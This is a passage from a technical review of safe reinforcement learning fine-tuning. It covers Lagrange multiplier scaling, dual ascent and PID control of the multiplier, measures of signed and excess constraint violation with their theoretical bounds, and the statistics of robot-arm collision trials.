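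Algorithms also normalise their losses in different ways. Stooke and colleagues divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier doesn't cause destructively large policy updates. Cost then receives a share λ/(1 + λ) of the total weight, which is 39% for a multiplier of 0.65 and 99.93% for 1,500. These shares would still lead to very different behaviour, but doubling 1,500 to 3,000 would change almost nothing. OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation page lists two optional normalisations, a cap on the penalty and an adjustable starting value, so even two users of this software library can obtain multipliers that aren't comparable.

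The usable range differs between tasks even when the algorithm is the same. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The largest multiplier that preserved at least 75% of the reward earned with no penalty was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

Chen and colleagues don't say how their version of BEAR-lag normalised its losses, so the figure of 1,500 doesn't show that offline training overvalued safety by a factor of 2,300. Their practical conclusion still holds, because an engineer can't use a multiplier on an unknown scale without first working out how to convert it. The figure of 0.65 is also approximate. It is a starting value that they found to work by trial, and the equivalent in CarRun was 0.5.

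A common scale is possible. Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by

β = ‖∇R(π)‖ / ‖∇C(π)‖,

the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients, so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost an equal pull on the policy. In a navigation task, they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Learning differed sharply between the three versions without this correction and was nearly identical with it. However, Spoor and colleagues used the same correction throughout, and the best multiplier in their experiments still depended on the task and the limit. The correction removes differences in units, but it can't reveal how much reward a task offers for each unit of cost.

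### How long dual ascent takes to recover

If offline training gives no usable value for the multiplier, the obvious choice is to start it at zero, as Chen and colleagues did for their warm starts. The objective then excludes cost until the measured cost passes the limit, when dual ascent begins to raise the multiplier. This may explain part of the overshoot in HalfCheetah, where the pretrained policy's cost of 17 was under the limit of 20, so SAC-lag began by maximising reward alone. The excessive caution in BallCircle must have come from the critics rather than a heavy weight on cost, because the multiplier stays at zero while cost is below the limit.

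Dual ascent can be slow to correct a bad starting weight. In a hypothetical example, suppose the step size α is 0.001, the cost limit d is 20, and the policy needs λ = 0.65. If λ starts at zero and cost holds steady at 90 per episode, each update adds 0.001 × (90 − 20) = 0.07. λ reaches 0.63 after nine updates and 0.70 after ten. With three live episodes per update, the policy has by then run 30 episodes, each 70 over the limit, for a total excess cost of 2,100.

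Suppose λ starts at 1,500 and the policy is so cautious that its cost is zero. Each update subtracts 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, so λ needs about 75,000 updates to reach 0.65. Fine-tuning in BallCircle lasted 500 updates, after which λ would still be 1,490.

The two cases differ partly because the starting errors differ in size, but dual ascent also lowers λ more slowly than it can raise it. Cost can't fall below zero, so λ never drops by more than αd, or 0.02, in one update. In a 200-step episode with a cost of up to 1 per step, it can rise by up to 0.18. Starting with λ too high causes no violations, but it can use up the whole interaction budget before the policy improves.

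The example holds cost constant, though in practice it would start to respond as λ changed. It also uses a step size ten times the 0.0001 that Chen and colleagues list. At their step size, with one adjustment per batch of three episodes, λ would need 93 updates to rise from zero to 0.65, and the excess cost would be about 19,500.

After correcting both critics, Chen and colleagues ran dual ascent with the weight starting either at zero or at a tuned value, which was 0.65 in BallCircle and 0.5 in CarRun. The algorithm controlled cost effectively when it started from the tuned values, but starting from zero led to significant violations and slower learning. Finding the tuned values took trial runs, and every trial on a physical machine incurs cost.

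### Why not just take larger steps?

Raising α to 0.01 in the example would bring λ to 0.7 after one update. But dual ascent keeps increasing λ for as long as cost is over the limit, and a policy takes time to change. If cost stays at 90 for five updates, λ reaches 3.5. If cost then drops to zero, λ falls by 0.2 per update and takes 15 updates to get back below 0.65. By then the policy may have become far too cautious, and λ can overshoot in the other direction.

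Stooke and colleagues trace these cycles to the rule itself. Let x stand for the policy's parameters and g for C(π) − d, and treat training as continuous. Combining the equation for the policy's movement with the one for λ gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

where dots mark rates of change and A depends on the curvature of the reward and cost functions. This is the equation of a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the policy back towards the limit, while A supplies the friction. With too little friction, the policy swings past the limit repeatedly. In one of their experiments with a four-legged robot, cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ peaking a quarter of a cycle after cost.

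People who use these methods are familiar with the problem. *Case Study*, a worked comparison from the OmniSafe library, attributes the large oscillations of one popular Lagrangian algorithm to the difficulty of setting its starting value and learning rate. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) finds that multipliers often oscillate in off-policy algorithms, which include SAC-lag, and links this to repeated sampling of policies with both high reward and high risk.

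### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Engineers have long dealt with similar oscillations in thermostats, motors and other machines by using proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Stooke and colleagues were the first to apply it to the Lagrange multiplier in reinforcement learning. At each update they measure the excess e = C − d, then set

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D)

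where K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed gains, I is the running sum of past excesses, and D is the latest rise in cost. Both I and D are reset to zero whenever they would become negative.

The integral term, K_I I, is equivalent to dual ascent because the formula reduces to that earlier rule when the other two gains are zero. It builds up slowly, but it is needed because it is the only term left once cost has settled at the limit, where e and D are both zero.

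The proportional term, K_P e, responds to the current excess. In the invented example, with cost at 90 and K_P = 0.01, it adds 0.01 × 70 = 0.7 to the multiplier. The multiplier therefore passes 0.65 after one batch of three episodes and a total excess cost of 210, compared with ten batches and 2,100 for dual ascent. The term shrinks as cost falls, adding only 0.1 at a cost of 30, so it has little effect once the policy has responded. In the oscillator equation, it changes A to A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ, which can only increase the friction.

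The derivative term, K_D D, can raise the multiplier when cost is rising but still below the limit. Suppose cost goes from 5 to 15 between updates, the running sum I is still zero, and K_P and K_D are both 0.01. The proportional term is −0.05, since cost is 5 below the limit, and the derivative term is +0.10. The multiplier is therefore 0.05, whereas dual ascent would have left it at zero. D is zero when cost falls, so the term never slows the decrease by lowering the multiplier.

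Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on robot navigation tasks in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation. For integral gains below 0.1, it also reduced the total cost above the limit during training in all four environments tested. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the four-legged robot's task. Dual ascent with a very large step also kept cost under control, but λ swung between extremes and the policy earned less reward.

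These policies learned from scratch over tens of millions of steps, while Chen and colleagues' BallCircle runs lasted 300,000 steps. The PID results therefore show that PID control can damp oscillations, but not that it can correct a bad starting value within a short fine-tuning run.

Later comparisons are also less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and dual ascent, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a car drives to goals, average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 with dual ascent, but the highest-cost 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 with dual ascent.

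Spoor and colleagues found no consistent winner either. They trained policies with dual ascent and with PID control on eight tasks, with two cost limits each. Averaged over ten seeds, the final cost was within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases with dual ascent and in 9 with PID control. Even a fixed multiplier, chosen for each limit from their earlier sweep, met the limit in only 9. The comparison isn't a fair test of PID control in general, because it used a single setting with no derivative term. The integral gain was 0.0001, while the step size for dual ascent was 0.035, so their PID controller accumulated past violations far more slowly.

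*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) regards this sensitivity as PID control's main weakness, because engineers have to retune the gains for each environment. Its alternative continuously estimates unmodelled disturbances to the cost and compensates for them.

### Gains that change during fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues instead let the gains adjust themselves. Their fine-tuning method, Marvel, first corrects the critics using the recorded data and then controls λ with what they call adaptive PID. They want strong control early, when the corrected critics encourage exploration, and gentler control once cost is near the limit. After each update of λ, the gains change as follows:

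K_P ← clip(K_P · (1 + a(c̄ − d)/c̄))

K_I ← clip(K_I · (1 + b(c̄ − d)/c̄))

K_D ← clip(K_D · (1 + g·σ/c̄))

Here c̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent costs, after smoothing, and a, b and g are small coefficients, all 0.05 in the experiments. The clip function keeps each gain between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value.

The first two gains grow by 3.9% per update when c̄ = 90 and d = 20, and shrink by 5% per update when c̄ = 10. The derivative gain grows when cost is volatile and never shrinks, because σ can't be negative. Chen and colleagues suggest resetting it when the environment changes.

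The formulas change the gains more abruptly when cost is very low. At c̄ = 1, the multiplying factor is 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.05, so a single update cuts K_P and K_I from their initial values to their minimum. If cost then jumped to 90, they would take about 60 updates to recover. The controller could therefore be at a tenth of its initial strength when a policy that starts out very cautious commits its first serious violation.

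In the ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component at a time, Chen and colleagues kept the corrected critics and varied the method for updating λ. Dual ascent took much longer to bring cost down. PID control with fixed gains kept average cost close to the limit, but cost fluctuated widely and was often well above it. They explain that the controller overreacts because fixed gains can't weaken as cost approaches the limit. PID control with adaptive gains gave the steadiest cost and the best reward.

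Such fluctuations add excess cost even when the average meets the limit. For example, if the limit is 20 and half the episodes cost 5 while the other half cost 35, the average cost is 20, but the excess cost averages 7.5 per episode.

Adaptive gains also helped when the initial gains were poor. When Chen and colleagues used gains from FSRL, a public library of safe RL algorithms, fine-tuning got much worse. Letting those gains adapt recovered some of the reward and made the cost more stable. Coefficients between 0.01 and 0.5 led to similar results by the end of training. Chen and colleagues used the same settings in all their environments, which partly answers the complaint about retuning, although the cost limit was always 20.

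It is less clear how the controller corrects λ as fast as the results suggest. Chen and colleagues list initial gains of 0.0001 for K_P and 0.00001 for the other two, so their K_P is a hundredth of the one in the invented example. With cost held at 90 and one adjustment per batch of episodes, λ would take about 120 updates to reach 0.65, compared with 93 for dual ascent at their listed rate. Yet they report near-optimal policies in BallCircle after 20 updates. λ may change many times per batch, since their pseudocode places its update inside the loop of gradient steps. Otherwise, the corrected critics may have contributed more to this result than the controller did.

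### Feedback comes after the cost

Every version of this control calculates λ from the cost of completed episodes. In the invented example, even the fast proportional response came after three episodes and 210 units of excess cost, and the policy still had to learn from the new weight before its behaviour changed. The derivative term helps when cost climbs gradually, but it can't raise λ in advance if cost jumps from 17 to 90 from one batch to the next.

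Smoothing adds a further delay. A few episodes give a noisy estimate of average cost, so Stooke and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both compute the proportional term from a moving average. Spoor and colleagues give the newest reading a weight of 5%. If the average starts at zero, a first excess of 70 then counts as 3.5, and a gain of 0.01 raises λ by 0.035 instead of 0.7.

A higher multiplier helps only if the cost critic predicts higher costs for dangerous actions than for harmless ones. With uncorrected critics, adaptive PID performed much like an ordinary warm start. Chen and colleagues added the same controller to JSRL, a method that uses the pretrained policy to guide a new one, and its cost in BallCircle was still 165 at the end of training.

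Even a well-tuned controller regulates only the average cost. Spoor and colleagues warn that individual runs can still break the limit when the average is within it, and they ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. With a training limit of 10 and a real limit of 20, a policy at a cost of 17 would already face a positive multiplier. The stricter limit reduces reward, especially in tasks where reward rises steeply with cost.

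## How should violations during fine-tuning be counted?

A controller that keeps average cost at the limit can still let half of the training episodes exceed it. Whether a fine-tuning run looks safe therefore depends on which metric researchers use. The metrics all compare the same data, the costs c₁ to c_N of the N live episodes, with the cost limit d.

### Seven measures

| Measure | Formula | Question |
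|---|---|---|
| Final cost | average episode cost of the last policy | How costly is the policy that fine-tuning produced? |
| Average training cost | Σc_k / N | How much did an average training episode cost? |
| Cost per environment step | Σc_k / number of live steps | How quickly did cost build up while the policy was acting? |
| Signed violation | Σ(c_k − d) | Was the total cost more than N times the limit? |
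| Excess cost | Σmax(0, c_k − d) | How much cost above the limit did the episodes add up to? |
| Violation count | number of episodes with c_k > d | How many episodes went over the limit? |
| Physical failures | number of collisions, breakages or human interventions | How often did something actually go wrong? |

Final cost describes only the policy that comes out of training, so it leaves out any harm done on the way there.

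Average training cost includes every episode, so low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. Suppose the first ten episodes have an average cost of 30 and the policy then settles at 15 per episode. After another 90 episodes the average is 16.5, below a limit of 20, although the harm in the first ten episodes is unchanged. A researcher can therefore lower the average by training for longer.

Cost per environment step ranks runs in the same order as average training cost if all episodes have the same length, but the rankings can differ when episodes end early. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. A policy that always crashes after 10 steps has the same episode cost as one that always crashes after 200, but its cost per step is 0.1 instead of 0.005. However, researchers can't compare cost per step directly with d, which applies to whole episodes.

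Signed violation is the sum of each episode's cost minus the limit d, so episodes below the limit offset cost above it elsewhere in the run. Over N episodes, it equals N times the difference between the average training cost and d, so it adds no information for a reader who already knows the average, N and d.

Excess cost prevents this cancellation by counting episodes under the limit as zero, but it leaves out the cost that the limit allows. Ten episodes that each cost 19 have no excess under a limit of 20, yet if each unit of cost is a collision, the robot has collided 190 times. Excess cost also doesn't distinguish one large violation from many small ones. Under the same limit, a single episode that costs 150 has the same total excess, 130, as 130 episodes that each cost 21.

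The violation count ignores how far an episode exceeds the cost limit, so episodes with costs of 21 and 200 each add one violation. Counting physical failures measures harm directly, whereas cost is often a proxy for it. However, researchers have to decide what qualifies as a failure, and the count leaves out near misses.

### Three runs of ten episodes

Three invented runs, each with a cost limit of 20, show how much the choice of counting method matters. In run A, the first five episodes have costs of 100, 60, 30, 20 and 18, and the last five have costs of 15 each. In run B, every episode has a cost of 22. In run C, the cost alternates between 40 and 0, ending at 0. The table uses the last episode's cost as the final cost.

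| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| Average training cost | 30.3 | 22 | 20 |
| Signed violation | 103 | 20 | 0 |
| Excess cost | 130 | 20 | 100 |
| Episodes over the limit | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Each run is the safest by at least one measure. Run C has the lowest final cost, average training cost and signed violation, and run B has the lowest excess cost. Run A has the fewest episodes over the limit, but it is the worst by average training cost, signed violation and excess cost. If every episode lasts 200 steps, the average cost per step is about 0.15 for run A, 0.11 for run B and 0.10 for run C, which is the same ranking as by average training cost.

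Run A resembles a warm start that overshoots and then recovers, with 120 of its 130 units of excess in the first two episodes. Run B exceeds the limit slightly in every episode, so it looks much worse by violation count than by excess cost. Run C's final cost depends on when training stops, and would have been 40 if training had stopped one episode earlier.

The right measure depends on how the harm accumulates. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) argue for measures without cancellation, giving two examples of harm that good episodes can't offset. Repeated violations in power-grid regulation build up mechanical or thermal stress, and a few severe breaches in automated anaesthesia may cause irreversible harm. Excess cost suits the power grid because stress adds up. For anaesthesia, the cost of the worst episode seems more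 important, and excess cost doesn't measure it. The worst episodes in runs A, B and C had costs of 100, 22 and 40.

### Signed and excess violation in theory

Learning theorists make the same distinction when they prove limits on how much a learner can violate a constraint. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, study problems with a finite number of states and actions, in which the learner initially knows neither the costs nor the effects of its actions. Their measures use the expected cost C(π_k) of the policy in episode k instead of the cost observed in that episode:

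signed violation = Σ(C(π_k) − d)

excess violation = Σmax(0, C(π_k) − d)

Efroni and colleagues call both measures regrets. In learning theory, regret is the total shortfall against a benchmark over all of learning. For these two regrets, the benchmark is the limit. A separate regret for reward compares each policy with the best policy that respects the limit. Later papers call the signed version "weak" and the excess version "strong" or "hard".

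The excess violation is never smaller than the signed violation, so an upper bound on the excess violation also bounds the signed violation from above. An upper bound on the signed violation doesn't necessarily limit the excess violation. For example, if run C alternates between a policy with an expected cost of 40 and one with an expected cost of 0, its signed violation is zero and its excess violation is 100.

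Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms and could bound the excess violation for only two of them. Those two use linear programming to solve the entire constrained problem again before each episode. They choose a policy that meets the limit in an optimistic model of the environment that is consistent with the data so far. Any violation therefore comes from errors in the model, which shrink as the learner gathers data. The other two adjust a Lagrange multiplier step by step, as most practical methods do. Even with a perfect model, a multiplier that is temporarily too low can produce a policy over the limit. Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed violation for these two algorithms and left a stronger guarantee as an open question.

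For all four algorithms, the bound on excess violation grows in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes K, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the bound is 100√K, for example, the total excess is at most 1,000 after 100 episodes, an average of 10 per episode, and at most 10,000 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 1 per episode. The learner may keep violating the limit, but the average excess shrinks towards zero.

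Dual ascent helps explain why signed bounds are natural for Lagrangian methods. Each update adds α(C − d) to the multiplier λ, so as long as λ doesn't reach zero, its total change is α times the signed violation. A bound on λ therefore also bounds the signed violation. With α = 0.001 and one update per episode, run C raises λ by 0.02 after each costly episode and lowers it by 0.02 after each cost-free one, so λ ends where it started.

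Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that this kind of alternation comes from the algorithms themselves, not from a weakness in the proofs. Standard Lagrangian methods oscillate around the best safe policy, and only the average of their policies is guaranteed to converge. An algorithm could therefore achieve zero signed regret while being unsafe in every other episode. They give the example that driving overly safely in the next episode doesn't compensate for crashing a vehicle into a wall.

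A signed bound limits the expected cost of a mixture that picks one of the policies π₁ to π_K at random before each episode. This expected cost is the average of the C(π_k), so if the signed violation per episode is small, the mixture's cost is close to the limit or below it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses such a mixture and applies its cost limit to the average over a distribution of policies. A guarantee on the mixture is enough offline, but in online fine-tuning each policy has already acted by the time anyone can form the mixture.

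Alternating between unsafe and overly safe policies doesn't earn extra reward either. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), a study of learners that choose a controller in each round, finds that a policy can outperform the best safe policy only in rounds where it exceeds the budget. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* also limits the gain to λ* times the excess, where λ* is the ideal multiplier. The corresponding inequality for a CMDP is

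R(π) ≤ R* + λ*(C(π) − d)

where R* is the reward of the best safe policy. With λ* = 0.65, a policy with a cost of 40 can earn at most 13 more than R*, and a policy with a cost of 0 must earn at least 13 less. At best, run C therefore earns the same reward as a policy that never exceeded the limit.

### Bounding the excess

Müller and colleagues were the first to prove that the average excess shrinks under an efficient Lagrangian algorithm. They add two terms to the objective, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that depends on the square of the multiplier. The multiplier still responds to cost as usual, but the squared term also shrinks it by a small fraction at every update, which damps the oscillations.

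The added terms also change the problem slightly, so their weight has to be small when the run is long. The resulting bound on excess violation grows as K^0.93, almost as fast as the number of episodes, K. Halving the bound on average excess would take about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times under a square-root bound.

Even a weak bound on total excess caps the number of episodes that exceed the cost limit by a given amount. Each episode whose policy exceeds the limit by at least ε adds at least ε to the total, so there can be at most (total excess)/ε such episodes. If run A's costs are its policies' expected costs, its excess of 130 implies that at most three episodes were 40 or more over the limit, and there were two. Run C's signed violation of zero does not cap the number of such episodes.

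In simulations, Müller and colleagues compared their algorithm with the ordinary version on small random problems in which earning reward conflicted with meeting the constraint. The ordinary version kept violating the constraint throughout training, while the new one stabilized. However, the ordinary version performed better on signed regret. A larger learning rate made the ordinary version's oscillations faster but not smaller. The simulations used settings chosen by trial, because the settings from the proof would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

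Later work has improved the bounds considerably. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reached square-root growth with an efficient algorithm. The algorithm learns the policy with a method designed for rewards that can change adversarially, and it uses a different update for the multiplier. In the comparison by Zuo and colleagues, *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) has the same rate for excess violation. It also covers constraints that change adversarially between episodes.

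Zuo and colleagues reduced the bound on total excess violation to nearly a constant by training against a stricter limit than the real one. The safety margin is large at first, when the learner's estimates are poor, and shrinks as they improve. Earlier methods also used margins, but only ensured that the margins added up to more than the errors over the whole run. This is enough for signed violation, because a large margin in one episode can offset an error in another. Excess violation doesn't allow such offsetting, so the margin has to stay large enough to cover the errors throughout training. Zuo and colleagues therefore make it shrink no faster than the errors do.

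The table compares how the bounds grow with the number of episodes T. The last two columns show the factor by which T must increase to halve the average, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Excess violation | Lost reward | To halve average excess | To halve average lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √T | √T | 4 | 4 |
| Müller and colleagues | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | about 20,000 | about 20,000 |
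| Stradi and colleagues | √T | √T | 4 | 4 |
| Zuo and colleagues | nearly constant | T^(5/6) | 2 | 64 |

Zuo and colleagues' method therefore gives up reward for safety. It also guarantees that the final policy approaches the best safe one. They note that methods with tighter bounds on lost reward often guarantee this only for an average of the policies. A bound on excess cost during training is separate from a guarantee about the final policy's cost.

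The multiplier update can also avoid cancellation by accumulating only positive estimated violations. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) does this as part of extending its method from signed to hard violation. With this change, run C in the dual ascent example would raise λ by 0.02 after each of its five costly episodes, so the multiplier would end 0.10 higher instead of returning to its starting value.

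Requiring zero violations makes some loss of reward unavoidable. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves a minimum loss for learners that start from a known safe policy and may never exceed the limit. Part of this loss is inversely proportional to the starting policy's safety margin, because the learner has to keep using that policy until it can tell which alternatives are safe. This has a direct parallel in fine-tuning, where the pretrained policy is the starting point. With a limit of 20, a pretrained policy with a cost of 17 has a margin of 3, and one with a cost of 11 has a margin of 9. Other things being equal, that part of the loss would be three times as large for the first policy.

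These theorems all assume conditions that the fine-tuning experiments don't meet, such as a small finite set of states or costs that are linear in known features, so they don't provide usable numbers for a neural network that controls a simulated car. But they do show that an algorithm with a guarantee on average cost may have no guarantee on excess cost.

### One costly episode is not a breach

The CMDP's limit d applies to a policy's expected cost, so a single episode that costs more than d doesn't show that the policy broke the limit. Suppose a policy's episodes cost 0 or 30 with equal probability, and the limit is 20. The policy's expected cost is 15, which is under the limit, but half of its episodes are over it, and the excess cost averages 5 across all episodes.

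A policy can also breach the limit when most of its episodes are free of cost. If a driving policy spends all 300 steps outside its lane in one episode out of ten and incurs no cost in the other nine, its expected cost is 30, which is above the limit.

Excess cost calculated from single episodes therefore differs from excess violation in the theorems. On average, it is at least as large, because episodes that fall below the limit by chance don't offset those that rise above it. For example, the same ten episode costs in run C could arise in two ways. If a learner switches between a policy with an expected cost of 40 and one with an expected cost of 0, the excess violation is 100. If a single policy produces costs of 40 and 0 at random with equal probability, its expected cost is exactly 20 and the excess violation is zero.

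Running several episodes with each policy helps to separate the two cases. Chen and colleagues run three per policy update. If the cost limit is 20 and the three episodes have costs of 0, 30 and 30, their average is 20, so the estimated violation for that policy is zero. The total excess cost over the three episodes is still 20, because two of them exceed the limit by 10 each.

Both calculations are valid, but they serve different purposes. An engineer needs estimates of expected cost to judge whether each policy complied with the CMDP, and the costs that actually occurred to judge how much harm the run caused. For example, a motor that overheats whenever an episode's cost passes 20 can still overheat under a policy whose expected cost is 15.

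### How reporting practice developed

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning commonly compare algorithms by the reward and cost of the final policy. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed also reporting the average cost over all of training, because they expected training to move from simulation into the real world, where mistakes during learning cause harm. The paper also proposed constrained RL as the standard formalism for safe exploration and introduced the Safety Gym tasks. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), presented the tasks as a standardised way to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while learning.

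Their measure includes the costs incurred during training, but it averages them over episodes. Run C would therefore score 20 per episode, the same as a run in which every episode had a cost of 20.

Offline safe RL brought attention back to the trained policy, since offline training causes no live violations to count. The DSRL benchmark reports normalised cost, which is essentially a policy's average episode cost divided by the limit. A policy exactly at the limit scores 1, and one with an average cost of 30 under a limit of 20 scores 1.5. This puts tasks with different limits on a common scale, but averaging across tasks again lets low costs in one task offset violations in another. A method with normalised costs of 0.2 in one task and 1.8 in another averages 1.0, even though its cost in the second task is nearly twice the limit.

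When researchers average raw costs across tasks, one high-cost task can also dominate the result. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned policies on five camera-based navigation tasks and reported an average final cost of 0.54. One task, in which a simulated robot presses buttons, had a cost of 2.1, which was 78% of the total across all five. The same task contributed 89% of the total for SafeDreamer, one of the methods they compared it with, so comparing the averages gives little information about the other four tasks.

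Cao and colleagues also plot "cost regret", which they define as the average cost throughout the training phase. This is close to the 2019 measure, but it is not regret in the theoretical sense because it doesn't subtract a limit and is an average instead of a running total. Under a limit of 20, a policy that incurs a cost of exactly 20 in every episode has a cost regret of 20 per episode, although its signed and excess violations are both zero.

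The difference is smaller when the aim is to avoid all cost, as in FOSP's safety objective. Cost can't be negative, so when the limit d is 0, no episode can fall below it and offset the others. Signed violation and excess cost then both equal the total cost, which is the average times the number of episodes. The misleading name still matters for comparisons with theory, where a small regret means that violations are small relative to a stated limit.

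Chen and colleagues plot fine-tuning cost against policy updates. A reader has to multiply the number of updates by three to get the number of live episodes, and estimate the area under the curve to get the total cost. Reporting only the final cost can leave out large violations during training. Their CarRun warm start from CPQ finished under the cost limit, but if its cost changed linearly between the three values in the earlier table of warm starts, its average training cost was about 46 and its total excess about 39,000.

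Each point on the curve used for this estimate is an average over five random seeds, so seeds below the cost limit can offset seeds above it. If the limit is 20 and two seeds have costs of 40 and 0, their average is 20 and shows no excess, although the first seed exceeded the limit by 20. Smoothing a curve over time has the same effect. Researchers should therefore calculate excess cost separately for each run before averaging across runs.

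Robot experiments often count failures instead of cost. Cao and colleagues tested a robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles absent from the recorded data. Over 20 trials of one task, the arm collided in 50% before fine-tuning, 40% during it and 20% afterwards. The figure for collisions during fine-tuning is useful because it separates the risk of learning from the safety of the final policy.

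*Failure-Aware RL* counts failures that require human intervention, such as a ball rolling out of reach. In simulation, it counts episodes with such a failure over one million fine-tuning steps, while on the robot it counts failed state-action pairs over 50 training episodes. A ball that stays out of bounds for ten recorded steps could count as ten failures on the robot but one in simulation. The paper's headline reductions, 43.6% in simulation and 73.1% on the robot, are therefore based on different units. The robot count also includes a proxy for damage, because one task only assumes that the object is fragile and counts hitting the wall as a failure whether or not anything breaks.

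### A minimum set of figures

No single measure is enough, but a short list covers the main gaps. A report on a fine-tuning run should state the cost limit, whether costs are plain or discounted sums, and the numbers of live episodes and steps. For each run, it should then give

- the final cost, from separate evaluation episodes with the last policy
- the average training cost, including the cost that the limit allows
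- the excess cost, calculated episode by episode before any averaging across seeds
- the number of episodes over the limit and the cost of the worst one
- the number of physical failures, if the policy controlled a real machine, with the rule for counting them.

Signed violation doesn't need its own entry, because readers can calculate it from the average, the limit and the number of episodes. Claiming that every policy met the CMDP limit also requires reporting an estimate of each policy's expected cost and the number of episodes used to compute it.

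For run A, the basic entry would list a limit of 20, ten episodes, 2,000 steps, a final cost of 15, an average training cost of 30.3, an excess cost of 130, three episodes over the limit and a worst episode cost of 100. Publishing the full list of episode costs would be better, because readers could recalculate the training figures for a different limit.

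## How far can a reported violation figure be trusted?

Even when a results table uses the right measure, its figures can mislead because each is an estimate from a limited number of episodes and training runs. The uncertainty is greatest on physical robots, where every trial takes time and a failure can break something. The robot-arm experiment by Cao and colleagues is a useful example.

### Twenty trials with a robot arm

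The robot was a Franka Panda, a seven-jointed arm that had to reach a target without touching any obstacle. For pretraining, Cao and colleagues steered the arm by remote control and recorded 200 movements, 50 of which included a collision with an obstacle. They then created three unfamiliar tasks by changing the shape of the obstacles, changing the shape of the target and adding obstacles. Fine-tuning lasted 40 gradient steps (small adjustments to the networks). Each reported rate is a percentage of 20 trials. The table converts these rates into numbers of trials with a collision and adds a p-value for the change between before and after fine-tuning.

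| Task | Before | During | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.02 |
| All | 32 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0.001 |

On task 1 the collision rate fell from 50% to 20% after fine-tuning, but each rate is based on only 20 trials. The 95% confidence interval is 27% to 73% before fine-tuning and 6% to 44% after it. The lower limit of the first interval is 27% because a policy with that true rate would still collide in ten or more of 20 trials 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is calculated the same way, using the chance of ten or fewer collisions.

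The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether the policy improved. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, note that when intervals overlap, the difference itself needs to be analyzed. Fisher's exact test, which produced the p-values, does this for counts. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, the 14 collisions on task 1 would have fallen at random among the 40 trials, and a split at least as uneven as 10 and 4 would have occurred about 10% of the time.

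A p-value of 0.10 is weak evidence of an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues advise against pass/fail significance tests partly because readers mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no improvement. The task 1 data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to one of about 50 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 50% to 20%, the experiment would have needed 40 to 45 trials of each policy.

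### What the three tasks show together

The collision rate fell on all three tasks. Across all 60 trials, it fell from 53% to 23%, a reduction of 30 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 13 to 47, so luck in the individual trials is an unlikely explanation. The fine-tuned policies were still far from safe, and their true average collision rate could plausibly be anywhere between 13% and 36%.

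The change in risk during fine-tuning is less clear. The arm collided in 42% of those trials, 12 points below the starting rate, but the interval for the difference runs from 29 points lower to 6 points higher. The total harm is also unknown, because Cao and colleagues report the number of gradient steps but not the number of live episodes. At a collision rate of 40%, 20 episodes would mean 8 collisions, and 100 would mean 40.

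The combined p-value also supports only the claim that these fine-tuned policies collided less than the policy they started from. Whether a new fine-tuning run would do as well depends on how much runs vary, and the table doesn't include repeated runs on any task. If fine-tuning were equally likely to raise or lower the collision rate, it would still lower the rate on all three tasks one time in eight.

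In an appendix, Cao and colleagues use pictures of example runs to compare their method on the robot with an earlier one, SafeDreamer, and write that their method can learn with zero constraint violations. That claim can only describe the pictured runs, since their table implies 14 collisions in 60 trials even after fine-tuning.

### When nothing goes wrong

A clean record means little without the number of trials behind it. If a policy fails in a proportion p of episodes, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

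p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

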